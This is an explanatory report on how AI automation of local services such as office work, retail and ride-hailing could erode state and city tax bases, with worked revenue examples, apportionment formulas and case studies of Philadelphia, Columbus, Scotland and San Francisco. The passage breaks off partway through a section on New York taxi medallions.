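# How AI automation of local services could erode state and local tax bases

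## Which state and city taxes depend on local workers?

Automation of local services means that software or machines take over work that people nearby used to do, such as driving passengers, staffing a shop counter, answering a company's phones or processing its invoices. Computers have done some of this work for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range to include driving a taxi and a good deal of office work. This changes what governments can tax in the place where the work used to happen. A driver earns income in a known place and usually lives and shops nearby. When software replaces the driver, the money that went to the driver's pay may instead become a lower fare, a payment to a software supplier in another state, or company profit that another government taxes or that goes untaxed.

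A subnational government is any government below the national level, such as a state, province, county or city. Its tax base is the income, spending or property it taxes, and its revenue is the tax rate times the base. A city that keeps its tax rates the same still loses revenue if its base shrinks or moves elsewhere. How much it loses depends on which taxes it levies, and governments use very different mixes of taxes, mostly for reasons unrelated to automation.

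### Taxes on pay

A personal income tax covers most of what a person receives in a year, including wages, interest, dividends, pensions, business profits, and gains from selling assets such as shares. It is the largest tax for American states, supplying 33.7% of their combined tax revenue in fiscal year 2025, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Raise Their Tax Dollars* (2026). Wages make up most of the base, so it grows with employment and pay, but investment income varies much more. State receipts from the tax fell 16%, from $547.6 billion in 2022 to $461.7 billion in 2023, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *State Government Tax Collections, Individual Income Taxes in the United States* (2026). They fell even though employers were adding jobs. Much of the drop came from a poor stock market and a round of state tax cuts.

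This breadth gives a state some protection against automation. The state loses the tax on the wage, but it can recover part of the loss if the extra profit reaches its own residents as dividends or share gains. California has benefited from such gains to some extent. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tax Revenue Trends* (2026) attributes the state's strong collections in the 2026 fiscal year to stock market gains and the AI boom. A state whose residents own few of the shares would recover little of the lost tax.

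A wage tax is narrower because it falls only on earnings, not on profits or investment income. Its base is the number of jobs multiplied by average pay, and lately nearly all of the growth has come from pay. For fiscal 2028, the firm that forecasts Philadelphia's revenue expects employment in the city and neighboring Delaware County to rise by 0.4% and total wages by 5.5%, according to the annual review by the Pennsylvania Intergovernmental Cooperation Authority, which oversees the city's finances (PICA, 2026). Wage tax revenue can therefore fall short of expectations if automation holds down raises, even if no one loses a job.

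A payroll tax has almost the same base, but employers owe it on the wages they pay. American states use payroll taxes mainly to fund unemployment insurance, which the Census Bureau leaves out of its tax totals. Australian states use them to fund general services. An employer that cuts a job saves the tax as well as the wage.

### Taxes on spending, property and business

A sales tax is a percentage of the price that a buyer pays for goods and, less often in the United States, services. General sales taxes bring in 30.9% of state tax revenue. The share rises to 45.4% when gross receipts taxes and special taxes on items such as fuel and alcohol are included, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Data Show Changes in Sources of State Tax Revenue Over 123 Years* (2026). Sales tax revenue depends on consumer spending. A household that loses a paycheck spends less, but it can draw on savings,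 unemployment benefits and perhaps a second earner's income, so spending tends to fall later than income and by less. If automation makes a taxable item cheaper, the tax on each purchase shrinks, though the buyer may spend the difference on something else, taxable or not.

Owners pay property tax each year on the assessed value of their land and buildings. The tax made up 71% of local tax revenue in the United States, ranging from 39% in Arkansas to 98% in New Jersey, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Local General Revenues by Source, by State, 2024*. In the long run its base depends on local jobs, since people pay more for houses and offices where there is work. In the short run the base barely reacts, because assessments run one to three years behind the market, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Local Governments in Northeast More Reliant on Property Taxes* (2013).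 In Columbus, Ohio, property tax receipts rose 4% in 2023 and then 32% in 2024, after the county finished a reappraisal that state law requires only every six years, with an update midway. A fall in property values would take just as long to affect the city's budget.

The corporate income tax falls on profit, which is a company's revenue minus costs such as wages. A firm that replaces staff with cheaper software therefore has more profit to tax, which in principle should offset lost wage tax revenue. But a company that operates in many places divides its profit among them by a formula, a method called apportionment, and the place that lost the job may get little of it. The tax also provides a small share of revenue. Subtracting individual income taxes from the $681.1 billion in FRED's *State Government Tax Collections, Total Income Taxes in the United States* (2026) leaves about $164 billion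 from companies, roughly 11% of state tax revenue. The share is about 1% for local governments.

A gross receipts tax applies to a business's total sales, with few or no deductions for costs. Because payroll generally isn't deductible, replacing a worker with software doesn't change the tax base as long as the firm's sales and prices stay the same. Oregon's corporate activity tax, in effect since 2020, is one example. The drawback is that companies with thin margins or losses also have to pay.

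User fees, often called charges in budget documents, are payments for a particular service. The Tax Policy Center's *What are the sources of revenue for state and local governments* lists tuition at state universities, hospital bills, sewerage, parking and highway tolls as examples. User fees supply 17% of local governments' general revenue. The amount they raise depends on how many people use the service, so parking revenue falls when commuters lose their downtown jobs and stop paying to park there.

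Local governments also get 30% of their general revenue from state grants. So when a state collects less income tax, a city or school district can get a smaller grant a year or two later, even if it levies no income tax itself.

### Two states and two cities

Oregon takes 63.7% of its tax revenue from personal income tax, the highest share of any state. Personal and corporate income taxes together account for 71%, according to Axios' *Oregon relies on income taxes more than any state* (2026). Florida has no personal income tax and takes 62.9% of its tax revenue from general sales taxes, the highest share of any state for that tax.

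If an employer in Oregon automates an office job, the state loses the income tax on that salary with the next paycheck. Florida has no personal income tax, so it would lose revenue from the same change only when the household cut its spending, and then only a few cents on each taxable dollar. The difference is mostly one of timing and degree, because Florida's main taxes also depend on people having incomes. Property and general sales taxes each make up about 37% of the state and local taxes collected there, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *State and Local General Revenues by Source, by State, 2024*. Florida also cannot tax a resident's gains from AI company shares, except when that person buys something.

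Individual income taxes are only 5% of local tax revenue nationally, and local governments in New York, Maryland, Ohio and Pennsylvania collect more than four-fifths of that. But in cities that tax earnings, the tax can be the main source of revenue.

Philadelphia expects $2.18 billion from its wage, earnings and net profits taxes in fiscal 2027, out of a general fund (the main operating budget) of $6.58 billion. Another $0.80 billion comes from a separate 1.5% levy on residents' earnings and profits. Together they make up 45% of the fund, compared with 15% from real estate tax. Almost all of the larger item is a tax on pay, since net profits account for under 2% of it over the city's five-year plan. It has also been the steadiest of the city's big taxes. PICA measured its year-to-year volatility over the past decade at 5.0%, against 14.1% for the tax on business income and receipts. One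 reason may be that education, medicine and government supplied about 45% of wage tax revenue in fiscal 2025, according to the City of Philadelphia's *FY2027 Budget in Brief*. Hospitals and universities tend to keep people on through a recession. The tax's past stability is weaker evidence of how it would hold up if they permanently needed fewer administrators.

Columbus depends on its income tax even more, for 77.5% of its 2026 general fund revenue, but the tax is designed differently. The city charges 2.5% on both pay and the net profits of businesses operating within its limits. The city auditor reported in *2026 Official Revenue Estimate* (Kilgore, 2025) that automation and offshoring had cut back-office jobs in several industries, and that higher profits tax collections and hiring in other fields had partly offset the effect. Individuals are expected to pay about $1.07 billion in 2026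 and businesses $196 million, so revenue from the tax on profits would have to rise more than 5% to offset a 1% fall in revenue from the tax on pay. The city also refunds tax to commuters who work from home outside its boundaries, because the tax depends on where the work is done. That rule is awkward to apply when a server does the work.

### Where the profit belongs to another government

Most American states tax both wages and profits, so they keep some claim to income that shifts from one to the other. In several other countries, the tax on wages goes to one level of government and the tax on profits to another, so the shift moves revenue between them.

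Australia is the clearest case, because its states levy payroll tax while the national government collects personal income tax and company tax. If a Sydney insurer replaces a claims clerk with software, New South Wales loses the payroll tax on the clerk's salary. The national government loses the clerk's income tax but collects company tax on any added profit. The states receive national grants, but these aren't tied to the lost job. Employers with payrolls below a threshold owe no payroll tax, so the revenue at risk comes from larger firms. It also depends on whose pay counts as wages, which New South Wales and Uber have fought over in court.

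Sweden's municipalities and regions get most of their revenue from a flat tax on earned income, which averages about 32%. The national government keeps the taxes on capital income and company profits, so when income shifts from wages to dividends, it leaves the local tax base. Two things partly offset this loss. Municipalities can still tax residents who lose their jobs, because pensions and unemployment benefits count as earned income, and an equalization system moves money toward places with weak tax bases. Finland's municipalities also tax earned income, but they receive a share of corporate tax too, so they can gain some revenue when income shifts from wages to profits.

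The Scottish Government sets the rates and bands of income tax on all income except savings and dividends (Roy and Ulph 2026, *Fiscal Sustainability in a Multi-Tiered Framework*). Taxes on savings, dividends and company profits go to the UK Government. If a Glasgow accountant's salary becomes a shareholder's dividend, the tax on that income goes to the UK Government instead of the Scottish Government.

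Scotland's budget is partly protected against a fall in income tax receipts. The UK Government pays Scotland a block grant, minus roughly what Scottish taxpayers would have paid under the UK's own income tax. For 2026–27 the Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Scotland's Economic and Fiscal Forecasts* (2026) expects £21.5 billion of Scottish income tax, of which only £969 million is a net gain to the budget after the deduction. If automation cut earnings by the same proportion across the whole UK, the deduction would shrink along with the receipts. The main risks to Scotland's budget are that earnings fall further there than in the rest of the UK, and that the UK Government then cuts the spending that determines the grant.

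Faster productivity growth does not necessarily improve public budgets. The Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Productivity and Fiscal Sustainability* (2023) modeled UK productivity growth 0.2 percentage points a year faster than its central projection. Scotland's average budget gap over 50 years widened from 1.7% to 2.0% of devolved spending because public sector wages and other costs rose by more than funding did. The model assumes that wages rise in step with productivity. If automation causes wages to grow more slowly than productivity, income tax receipts would be lower than in the model, but the public wage bill might be lower too.

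### Less room to wait

When revenue falls, a national government can usually borrow to cover ordinary spending for years, and many have a central bank that issues the currency they borrow in. States and cities have neither option. Nearly every American state is legally required to balance its operating budget, and states and cities mostly reserve long-term borrowing for capital projects. When their revenue falls short, they have to cut spending, raise taxes or draw on reserves, often within the year.

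Philadelphia's version is especially strict. After a fiscal crisis left the city unable to borrow at reasonable rates, a 1991 state law required it to produce a five-year plan every year with no projected deficit. The city can still spend more than it collects if earlier savings cover the gap, and it plans to do so through fiscal 2030. Under that plan, its reserves fall from 17.8% of revenue in fiscal 2026 to 6.4%, or about $460 million, in 2031. If wage tax revenue then came in 10% below plan and stayed there, those reserves would last less than two years. Cleveland, which gets over 63% of its funding from income taxes, has $70.3 million in its rainy-day reserve and $920 million of general fund spending.

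Scotland's limits are tighter still. For day-to-day spending, it may borrow only to cover forecasting errors, up to £600 million a year, and its reserve is capped at £700 million in 2023–24 prices. Roy and Ulph point out that a long-run problem, which for a national government would build up slowly as debt, therefore affects Scotland's annual budget immediately. Such reserves suit a recession, after which the tax base recovers, but they run out if the tax base moves away permanently.

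Direct exposure, in the table below, means revenue that goes when the job goes, before the household spends less or moves away.

| Tax | What its base depends on | Direct exposure to the loss of local jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | Jobs and pay, plus residents' investment and business income | High; partly offset if residents receive the profit |
| Wage tax | Number of jobs and average pay | Very high; no offset from profit |
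| Payroll tax | Wages paid by employers above any threshold | Very high at larger employers; none at exempt ones |
| Sales tax | Consumer spending on taxable items, and their prices | Low at first; grows as households cut back |
| Property tax | Assessed value of land and buildings | None at first; can appear years later |
| Corporate income tax | Company profit, and the share a place may tax | None; the base may grow |
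| Gross receipts tax | Businesses' total sales | None unless sales or prices fall |
| User fees | Use of particular public services | Low; mostly lost commuting and parking |

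## When a machine replaces a local worker, who can tax the income?

When an employer replaces a worker with software, the money that paid the worker's wages can go to lower prices, the employer's profit, the software supplier, or raises for the remaining staff. Most employers will do some of each, and the mix depends heavily on competition. A courier firm with a dozen rivals may have to pass nearly all of the saving on to its customers, while the only hospital in a county can keep more of it.

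Nobody reports a price cut as income, so no government collects income tax on it. A state with a sales tax can still recover some revenue, because customers usually spend what they save, and some of that spending is on taxable purchases in the state. The recovery is small, since states tax only part of what people buy and some of the customers may live elsewhere. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, therefore goes too far for these states when it argues that gains passed on as lower prices or free services escape tax altogether.

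Where the employer's profit is taxed depends on who owns the business. A partnership's profit goes straight onto the partners' personal tax returns, so a state with an income tax collects about as much from a resident partner's profit as it did from the worker's wages. If the employer is a corporation with customers in many states, those states divide its taxable profit, and shareholders pay tax on their dividends where they live. A city that taxes only wages collects nothing in either case. Columbus, which also taxes net profits, can recover a little of the lost revenue.

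The supplier spends most of the subscription revenue on chips, electricity and its own staff, who pay income tax where they live and work. The customer's state can tax the supplier's profit on the sale if it has the legal right to, and can charge sales tax on the subscription if its law covers software.

Raises for the remaining staff help the local budget most, because the state and city tax them like any other pay. This works only if those staff are local, and an employer that has replaced twenty clerks with software and two supervisors can hire the supervisors anywhere. Agrawal and Chen (2026), in *State and Local Tax Policy in a Time of Telework*, evaluate three ways to assign a worker's pay: to the state of residence, the state of the employer or the state where the work happens. A state that has lost both the office and the clerks may be unable to tax that pay under any of the three.

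### What happens to the tax on $1 million of wages

Suppose a firm cuts $1,000,000 of local wages and buys a $400,000 AI subscription from a company in another state, which earns $80,000 of profit on the sale. The firm saves $600,000. The firm's state has a 5% income tax, a 6% corporate tax and a 6% sales tax that applies to 35% of what people buy. It taxes a company's profit according to where its customers are (the single sales factor), so the supplier's $80,000 counts as earned in the state. The city has a 1% wage tax. For simplicity, assume that people spend everything they earn, the subscription is exempt from sales tax, and the laid-off workers earn nothing at first.

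| | Before | Customers get the saving | A local owner keeps the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| State income tax | $50,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| State sales tax | $21,000 | $12,600 | $12,600 |
| State corporate tax on the supplier | $0 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| **State total** | **$71,000** | **$17,400** | **$47,400** |
| City wage tax | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **State and city total** | **$81,000** | **$17,400** | **$47,400** |
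| **Loss** | | **$63,600** | **$33,600** |

If competition forces the firm to cut its prices by the full $600,000, the two governments lose $63,600. The old wages yielded 8.1 cents of tax per dollar, so the laid-off workers would have to find local jobs paying about $785,000 in total, or 79% of their former pay, to replace that revenue. If a local owner keeps the saving and reports it on a personal tax return, the loss is $33,600, and the workers would have to regain about 41% of their former pay.

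The two governments collect 8.1 cents on a dollar of local pay, 7.1 cents on a dollar of a local owner's profit, 2.1 cents on a dollar that customers save, and 1.2 cents on a dollar that the firm spends on the subscription. They collect the least in a variation on the example, where the firm is a national corporation with 10% of its customers in the state and all its shareholders elsewhere. The state can then tax only $60,000 of the extra $600,000 in profit, and it collects $3,600, or 0.6 cents on the dollar. In that case the two governments lose $72,600, and the workers must regain 90% of their pay to make up the loss.

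The city fares worse than the state. It loses its whole $10,000 whether customers or the owner get the saving, because its only tax in the example is on pay. The state loses 75% of its revenue if customers get the saving and 33% if the owner does. Only new local pay helps the city. If the firm spent the entire $600,000 on raises for its remaining local staff, the city would get $6,000 back, and the combined loss would shrink to $27,600.

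The sales tax figures are too high in every column because people pay federal taxes and save some money before they spend. If the customers live in another state, the state would not collect the $12,600. The example also assumes that the firm's own service is exempt from sales tax. If it were taxable, the $600,000 price cut would cost the state another $36,000. But a state that charged its 6% sales tax on the subscription would collect $24,000.

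The sums also leave out property tax, unemployment benefits, the cost of public health insurance for people who lose their coverage, and any knock-on effects. Laid-off workers spend less in local shops, which may then cut their own staff. But lower prices could bring the firm more customers, and it might hire people to serve them.

### How much of the pay comes back

The largest uncertainty in the example is how much the displaced workers earn afterward. Economists often approach it with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in 2018 and 2019, which treats production as a list of tasks. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which lowers the demand for labor. It also makes the product cheaper to produce, so people buy more of it or have more to spend on other things, and this raises the demand for people in the tasks that machines can't do. Over time, companies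 also create new tasks that people do better than machines.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to public finances in the European Union. In this version, every task takes an equal share of spending, so labor's share of income equals the share of tasks that people still do. Employees in the EU's private sector received 46.1% of value added in 2023. If machines took over another 5 in every 100 tasks, labor's share would fall to 41.1%, and the sector's value added would have to grow by about 12% to keep total pay the same.

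Whether it grows that much depends partly on how easily firms can get the machines. In the paper's main scenario, where firms can rent as much capital as they want at an unchanged price, wages rise by 2.8%. When the researchers hold the amount of capital fixed, wages fall by 9% to 10% because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks. The researchers suggest reading the fixed-capital case as the short run and the main scenario as the long run. On that reading, a government with a balanced-budget rule would have to balance its budget while wages are down, before any long-run gain.

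The model also assumes a single national labor market, which makes it less useful for a city. An insurer might close a call center in one city, lower premiums for customers across the country, and hire people elsewhere to look after the new system. Productivity gains and new tasks may offset displacement nationally but still leave the first city with less income to tax.

This is why the main argument against worrying about the tax base is stronger for a country than for a state. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that the tax base is safe unless labor's share of income drops steeply and the decline lasts for years. It considers this highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations and industries, as they did in earlier waves of technological change. Historical data partly support this view. *AI, Automation and Taxation*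 (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) examines labor's share of national income, after deducting the cost of worn-out equipment, in a sample of rich countries from 1995 to 2021. The share barely changed in most of them, though it fell in the United States.

Those figures end in 2021, before most companies had access to generative AI. They are also national, so they stay steady when a worker takes an equally good job in a neighboring state, even though the first state loses the income tax. The 79% in the example would be hard for workers to reach without leaving the state.

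In *The Smarter State?*, Agrawal and Fox (2026) argue that AI shifts income from labor to capital and moves state and local tax bases toward consumption and market-based activity. By that reasoning, a state that taxes what people buy, or taxes companies where their customers are, should keep more of its revenue than one that relies on taxing pay. Agrawal and Fox see much of this as a repeat of the problems that e-commerce and remote work have already caused. They also expect AI to make some public services cheaper, which would offset part of any loss, but the size of the saving depends on labor-intensive services such as schools.

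The owner's location can matter as much as the shift from labor to capital income. EU governments collect on average 37.0% of labor income and 19.6% of capital income, so they lose revenue when income moves from labor to capital, even if the owner lives nearby. Bastani and colleagues assumed that foreign investors would own all the capital added by automation. The budget gap widened by 2.9% of value added when governments taxed capital income only where the owner lived, but by 0.8% or less when they taxed it where the machines were. Most American states are in much the same position as a small country whose AI suppliers are all foreign, so how much revenue they lose depends a good deal on their legal right to tax companies based elsewhere.

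### When a state may tax an outside company

A place can tax a business only if the business has a sufficient connection with it, called nexus. Having staff or property in a state generally creates nexus. National governments have traditionally required this kind of physical presence before taxing a foreign company's profit. American states can also tax a company that has only an economic presence, which mostly means that it actively sells to customers there, according to *Changes in Federal Taxation of Multinational Corporate Groups* (2026), a guide from the Multistate Tax Commission, the agency that member states set up to coordinate their business taxes. An AI company with enough paying customers in a state can therefore owe corporate income tax there without having an office or employees in the state.

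Goods are an important exception. In 1959 the Supreme Court allowed Minnesota to tax the profit of an out-of-state cement company, and Congress responded the same year with Public Law 86-272. The law bars a state from taxing a company's income from selling tangible goods there if the company's only activity in the state is soliciting orders. Jaros (2025) notes in *The Impact of Single Sales Factor Apportionment on State Tax Revenues* that Congress has never amended it. The Multistate Tax Commission has published updated interpretations that don't have the force of law.

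The law doesn't protect the supplier in the example, because an AI subscription isn't a tangible good, but it can protect a retailer. Suppose a chain closes its shops in a state and ships the same goods to the same customers from an automated warehouse across the border. The state could tax the chain's profit because the chain had shops and staff there. Once they are gone, the state may lose that tax as well as its tax on the shop assistants' pay. If the warehouse is inside the state, the chain still has property there and owes tax on its profit. The law covers only taxes on net income, so it doesn't stop a state from charging sales tax or a gross receipts tax on the same orders.

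Nexus lets a state tax the supplier but doesn't determine how much of the profit it can tax. States disagree about where a sale of services or intangible products takes place. Kilpatrick's *State and Local Tax* (2026), a law firm's summary of the subject, describes the main divide as between newer market-based rules and older cost-of-performance rules. Market-based rules assign the sale to the customer's state, while cost-of-performance rules assign it to the place where the seller does the work, which for an AI company could be wherever it keeps its engineers or servers. A state with the older rule could collect nothing on the $80,000, even though a firm in that state bought the subscription.

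### How states divide a company's profit

When a company has nexus in several states, each state applies its own apportionment formula to the company's total profit. Most states once averaged the percentages of the company's total property, payroll and sales that were in the state. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the reasoning was that a business generates income through its customers, physical capital and workers. A formula based on sales alone emphasizes access to customers.

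The formula makes a large difference when a company automates. Suppose a company earns $100 million and has 10% each of its sales, payroll and property in one state. It replaces all its workers there with software but keeps its building and customers in the state, and it still has many employees elsewhere. For now, its total profit stays at $100 million.

| Formula | Share before | Share after | Profit the place can tax afterward | Who uses it |
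|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales alone | 10% | 10% | $10.0 million | Most US states |
| Half sales, a quarter each payroll and property | 10% | 7.5% | $7.5 million | Florida |
| Sales, payroll and property equally | 10% | 6.7% | $6.7 million | Alaska, Hawaii |
| Half sales, half payroll | 10% | 5% | $5.0 million | Canadian provinces, as a general rule |
| Payroll alone | 10% | 0% | $0 | German municipalities |

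Nearly all states now apportion corporate profit by sales alone, according to the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy's *A Revenue Analysis of Worldwide Combined Reporting in the States*. The entries for Alaska, Hawaii and Florida come from the Federation of Tax Administrators' *State Apportionment of Corporate Income* (2022). The rule can also vary within a state. New Hampshire apportions profit by sales for one of its business taxes and by all three factors for the other, the Tax Foundation reports.

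Canada's provinces divide most companies' profit based equally on revenue and on wages and salaries, with special formulas for industries such as banking. Germany relies most heavily on wages. Its municipalities levy a trade tax on business profits, and a company with sites in several of them generally divides its profit by the wages it pays at each, so a town that hosts a warehouse with hardly any staff can tax hardly any of the profit. German law already makes an exception for wind and solar farms, which employ almost nobody on site, and divides most of their profit by generating capacity.

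Under a formula that includes payroll, replacing local workers shifts taxable profit to the places where the company still has staff, which might be its headquarters or the city where its engineers live. If the company cut its staff by the same proportion everywhere, the state's share would remain 10% under every formula in the table, because the formulas depend on each place's share of the company's totals. Automation could also raise total profit. To make up for the state's smaller share, profit would have to grow by half under the formula with three equal factors and double under the Canadian formula, while no increase would help the German town.

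American states adopted sales-only formulas to attract employers, not with automation in mind. The payroll factor they dropped works like a tax on jobs, because a company that hires people in a state with one raises its own tax bill there. Iowa went first, and other states gradually followed after the Supreme Court upheld its formula in 1978. Jaros finds that forty states have changed their formulas since then, most commonly to sales alone.

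The switch to a sales formula protects a state's corporate tax when local jobs disappear, but only for companies that sell there. For example, a state full of back offices that process claims for insurance customers around the country collects income tax from the clerks but very little tax on the insurers' profit. If the insurers automate the back offices, the extra profit is apportioned to the states where the policyholders are.

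Sales formulas have also raised less revenue than some states hoped. Jaros compared states' taxable corporate income before and after they adopted these formulas. It was about 7% higher in the year after adoption than in the year before. Over eight years, however, the main estimate is a 29% fall, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so the safest reading is that the switch brought no lasting increase.

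One likely reason is "nowhere income", profit that no state can tax. When a company ships goods into a state where Public Law 86-272 protects it, a formula based only on sales assigns the profit to that state, which can't tax it. The state where the company has its staff and buildings can't tax the profit either, because its formula doesn't count payroll or property. Some states have a throwback rule, which counts such sales as if they had taken place in the state the goods came from. Nearly half the states have repealed a throwback or similar rule, and Jaros's estimates don't yet control for this.

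Companies can also challenge the formula. In March 2026, a California court let Smithfield Packaged Meats, a Virginia-based company, use the old three-factor formula instead of the state's sales-only rule, according to RSM (2026). The three-factor formula generally lowers the tax bill of a company with many customers and few workers in a state, and more companies will be in that position if automation spreads.

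### How the profit can shrink before anyone divides it

A formula can only divide the profit a company reports, and a large company has some control over that figure. In the first example, the AI supplier earned $80,000 on the subscription and paid $4,800 in state tax. Suppose the supplier had earlier transferred the rights to its model to an affiliate in a low-tax country and now pays that affiliate a $70,000 royalty. It deducts the royalty and reports a profit of $10,000, on which the state collects $600.

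Transfer pricing rules are meant to control this by requiring affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge, known as an arm's-length price. The rules are hard to apply to something like an AI model because nobody else sells the same one, so there is no market price to compare. A company can also move the legal rights to the model without moving any people or equipment. The Multistate Tax Commission calls the premise of an arm's-length price for such dealings faulty.

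Combined reporting avoids the problem by treating related companies that operate as one business as a single taxpayer. One affiliate's royalty payment is another's income, so the two cancel out, and the state applies its formula to the whole $80,000. Most states require some form of combined reporting. A minority let each company file separately, so companies can still use the same maneuver with an affiliate in another state. Some states also have add-back rules, which deny the deduction for certain payments to affiliates unless another government taxes the income.

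But most combined reports stop at the "water's edge", which leaves out most foreign affiliates. The Supreme Court has upheld the states' power to require their inclusion. States stopped requiring this in the 1980s under pressure from America's trading partners, according to the Multistate Tax Commission, and have since relied on federal rules to deal with profits that companies move abroad. Since 2017, federal law has brought more of that income back onto the American parent's return, though each state decides whether to tax it. In February 2026, California legislators introduced a bill that would end companies' option to file on a water's-edge basis starting in 2028, EY (2026) reported.

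A company can also have little taxable profit without moving any of it. The federal tax law of 2025 allows companies to deduct the full cost of much of their equipment and domestic research in the year they pay for it. An AI company with $1 billion in revenue and $700 million in running costs that spends $500 million on servers would report a loss of $200 million if it deducted the servers at once. If it had to spread the cost evenly over five years, it would deduct $100 million in the first year and report a profit of $200 million. A state with 10% of its customers and a 6% tax rate would collect nothing in the first case and $1.2 million in the second.

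The company's total deductions stay the same, so some of the tax is only delayed. But a company that buys more servers each year can delay that tax for a long time, and it can usually deduct past losses from later profits. The firm that automates can also delay tax if it buys robots instead of a subscription, since it writes off the robots against the extra profit they bring. Even a delay is a problem for a state that has to balance its budget every year.

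States usually start from the federal definition of taxable income, so the faster deductions also apply to state taxes unless a state passes a law to reject them. Arvold and Myers (2026), in *Quarterly State Income Tax Roundup*, found that states responded to the 2025 changes in widely different ways. Michigan rejected the new rules on equipment, research and interest costs, and Pennsylvania rejected those on research and interest, according to KPMG (2026). Maryland automatically rejects federal changes that would raise or lower its revenue by more than $5 million.

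If the AI supplier in the first example is losing money overall, its tax falls from $4,800 to zero. The loss to the state and city when customers get the full saving then rises from $63,600 to $68,400, and the displaced workers have to regain about 84% of their former pay.

### San Francisco takes payroll out of most of its formula

A gross receipts tax avoids the problem of missing profit because it applies to total sales, but it can still depend on local workers. In 2012, San Francisco voters decided to replace the city's payroll tax with a gross receipts tax. The old tax rose and fell with the economy and discouraged hiring, according to SPUR's *Gross Receipts Tax Reform* (2024), a voter guide from a local urban policy group. But when a company also operated elsewhere, the city still had to decide which receipts to count as San Francisco's, and for many industries it used payroll to do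 so.

To calculate its San Francisco tax, a bank or law firm multiplied its total receipts by the share of its payroll in the city. Retailers, transport companies and information companies used an average of their payroll share and their local sales. This tax on sales therefore fell when workers left the city, as happened during the pandemic, when office staff began working from homes elsewhere. The City of San Francisco's *Proposition M (2024)* (2025) estimates that reduced payroll shares cost the city about $485 million in 2021 from finance, information and professional services alone.

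The San Francisco Office of the Controller's *Recommended Reforms to the Business Tax System* (2024) shows how much tax a city could lose when one company moves its jobs. Its example is an information company with $30 billion in total receipts, $600 million of sales in the city and 20% of its payroll there. Under the rules of the time, the company owed the city $43.7 million. If it moved those jobs to San Jose, it would owe San Francisco $3.8 million and San Jose about $171,000. The office was writing about relocation and remote work, but replacing the same staff with software would have cut the company's San Francisco tax by the same amount.

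In November 2024, voters approved Proposition M by 69% to 31%. Since January 2025, most industries have used a formula weighted 75% to local sales and 25% to payroll, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) explains. Real estate and hotels have their own rules.

How much the new formula protects the city's tax base depends on where a company's customers are. If a delivery company with $100 million in receipts, all from San Francisco, replaced its local drivers with software run by staff in another city, its taxable receipts would fall to $50 million under the old half-and-half formula and $75 million under the new one. The new formula makes less difference for the Controller's information company, which sells almost everything elsewhere. Losing its local staff would have cut its taxable receipts from $3.3 billion to $300 million under the old formula, a drop of 91%, and would cut them from $1.95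 billion to $450 million under the new one, a drop of 77%. Payroll counts for only a quarter of the new formula, but the $30 billion company has 20% of its payroll in the city and only 2% of its sales.

The change also moved the tax burden from companies that employ people in the city to companies that sell there. The Controller's office estimated that under an early version of the plan, retailers as a group would pay 97% more and private education and health businesses 33% less. It explained that the higher taxes fall on businesses with a lot of San Francisco sales for each dollar of payroll. These include discount stores and online sellers, and a company that automates its local work becomes one of these businesses too.

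The reform voters approved also cut taxes for small businesses. The Controller expected the city to collect $40 million less a year for the first three years, out of about $1.4 billion in business taxes, and then to gain from rate increases in 2027 and 2028. It projected about $50 million a year in additional revenue after the 2029–30 fiscal year.

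## What did ride-hailing do to state and city revenue?

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft match passengers with drivers through a phone app, set the fare and keep part of it. They spread through American cities in the early 2010s, well before driverless cars were available for hire, and were an early case of a distant company taking over the running of a local service. The driver still lives nearby and earns most of the fare. But a company usually based elsewhere has replaced the mostly local taxi companies, dispatchers and license owners who used to take a cut.

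### Where the money from one ride goes

In its *Appellant's submissions* (2026) in an Australian tax case, Uber explained how it handles a fare. The passenger pays through the app when the trip ends. Uber collects the fare as the driver's agent, deducts a service fee for finding the passenger and handling the payment, and sends the driver the rest.

Suppose the fare is $20 and Uber keeps 25% (the real share varies from ride to ride). The driver gets $15 and spends $5 of it on fuel, insurance and wear on the car. A state with a 5% personal income tax collects 50 cents on the remaining $10. If Uber spends $4.50 of its $5 on running the service, it makes a profit of 50 cents. If the state also has a 6% corporate tax that counts sales by the customer's location, it collects 3 cents on that profit, for a total of 53 cents.

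If a local taxi company had taken the same $5 and spent $4.50 of it on dispatchers and office staff in the state, their pay would have yielded another 22.5 cents in income tax, for a total of 75.5 cents. The switch to Uber costs the state about 30% of its income tax on the ride, and the state would need 42% more rides to make up the difference. This example overstates the loss, since a taxi company also buys cars and insurance from suppliers outside the state.

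The number of rides grew, in some places by a lot. By 2019, the app companies in New York were carrying more passengers a day than yellow taxis had at their peak. Not all the income from these rides was new to the state, because some passengers had switched from the subway and some drivers had left other jobs. Even so, ride-hailing probably did little to reduce state income tax revenue, and may have increased it.

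The 3 cents of corporate tax is optimistic. Uber didn't report an annual operating profit until 2023, so for most of its history states had little profit to tax. For years it ran its rides outside the United States through a Dutch subsidiary, so other countries could mainly tax the fees it paid its local offices for marketing and support.

Ride-hailing reduced payroll tax revenue less than one might expect, because most American taxi drivers were already self-employed. They rented their cabs by the shift, and few had an employer who paid tax on their wages.

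It is harder to tell whether drivers report all they earn. Federal law requires payment companies to report a driver's gross fares only when they exceed $20,000 and come from more than 200 payments in a year. Congress lowered the threshold to $600 in 2021, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) postponed the change, and Congress restored the old threshold in 2025. A part-time driver who takes in $15,000 can therefore leave it off a tax return without creating an obvious mismatch with IRS records. But every app fare leaves an electronic record, while many taxi passengers used to pay in cash.

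### Medallions and parking

The clearest losses came from taxi medallions. A medallion is a license to operate one taxi, and New York kept the number low enough that owners could resell them at high prices. The city made more than $855 million between 2002 and 2014 by auctioning new medallions and taxing private resales. The price of a medallion passed $1 million, then fell to around $200,000 by 2018. The city had budgeted for revenue from more auctions, but officials kept postponing them.

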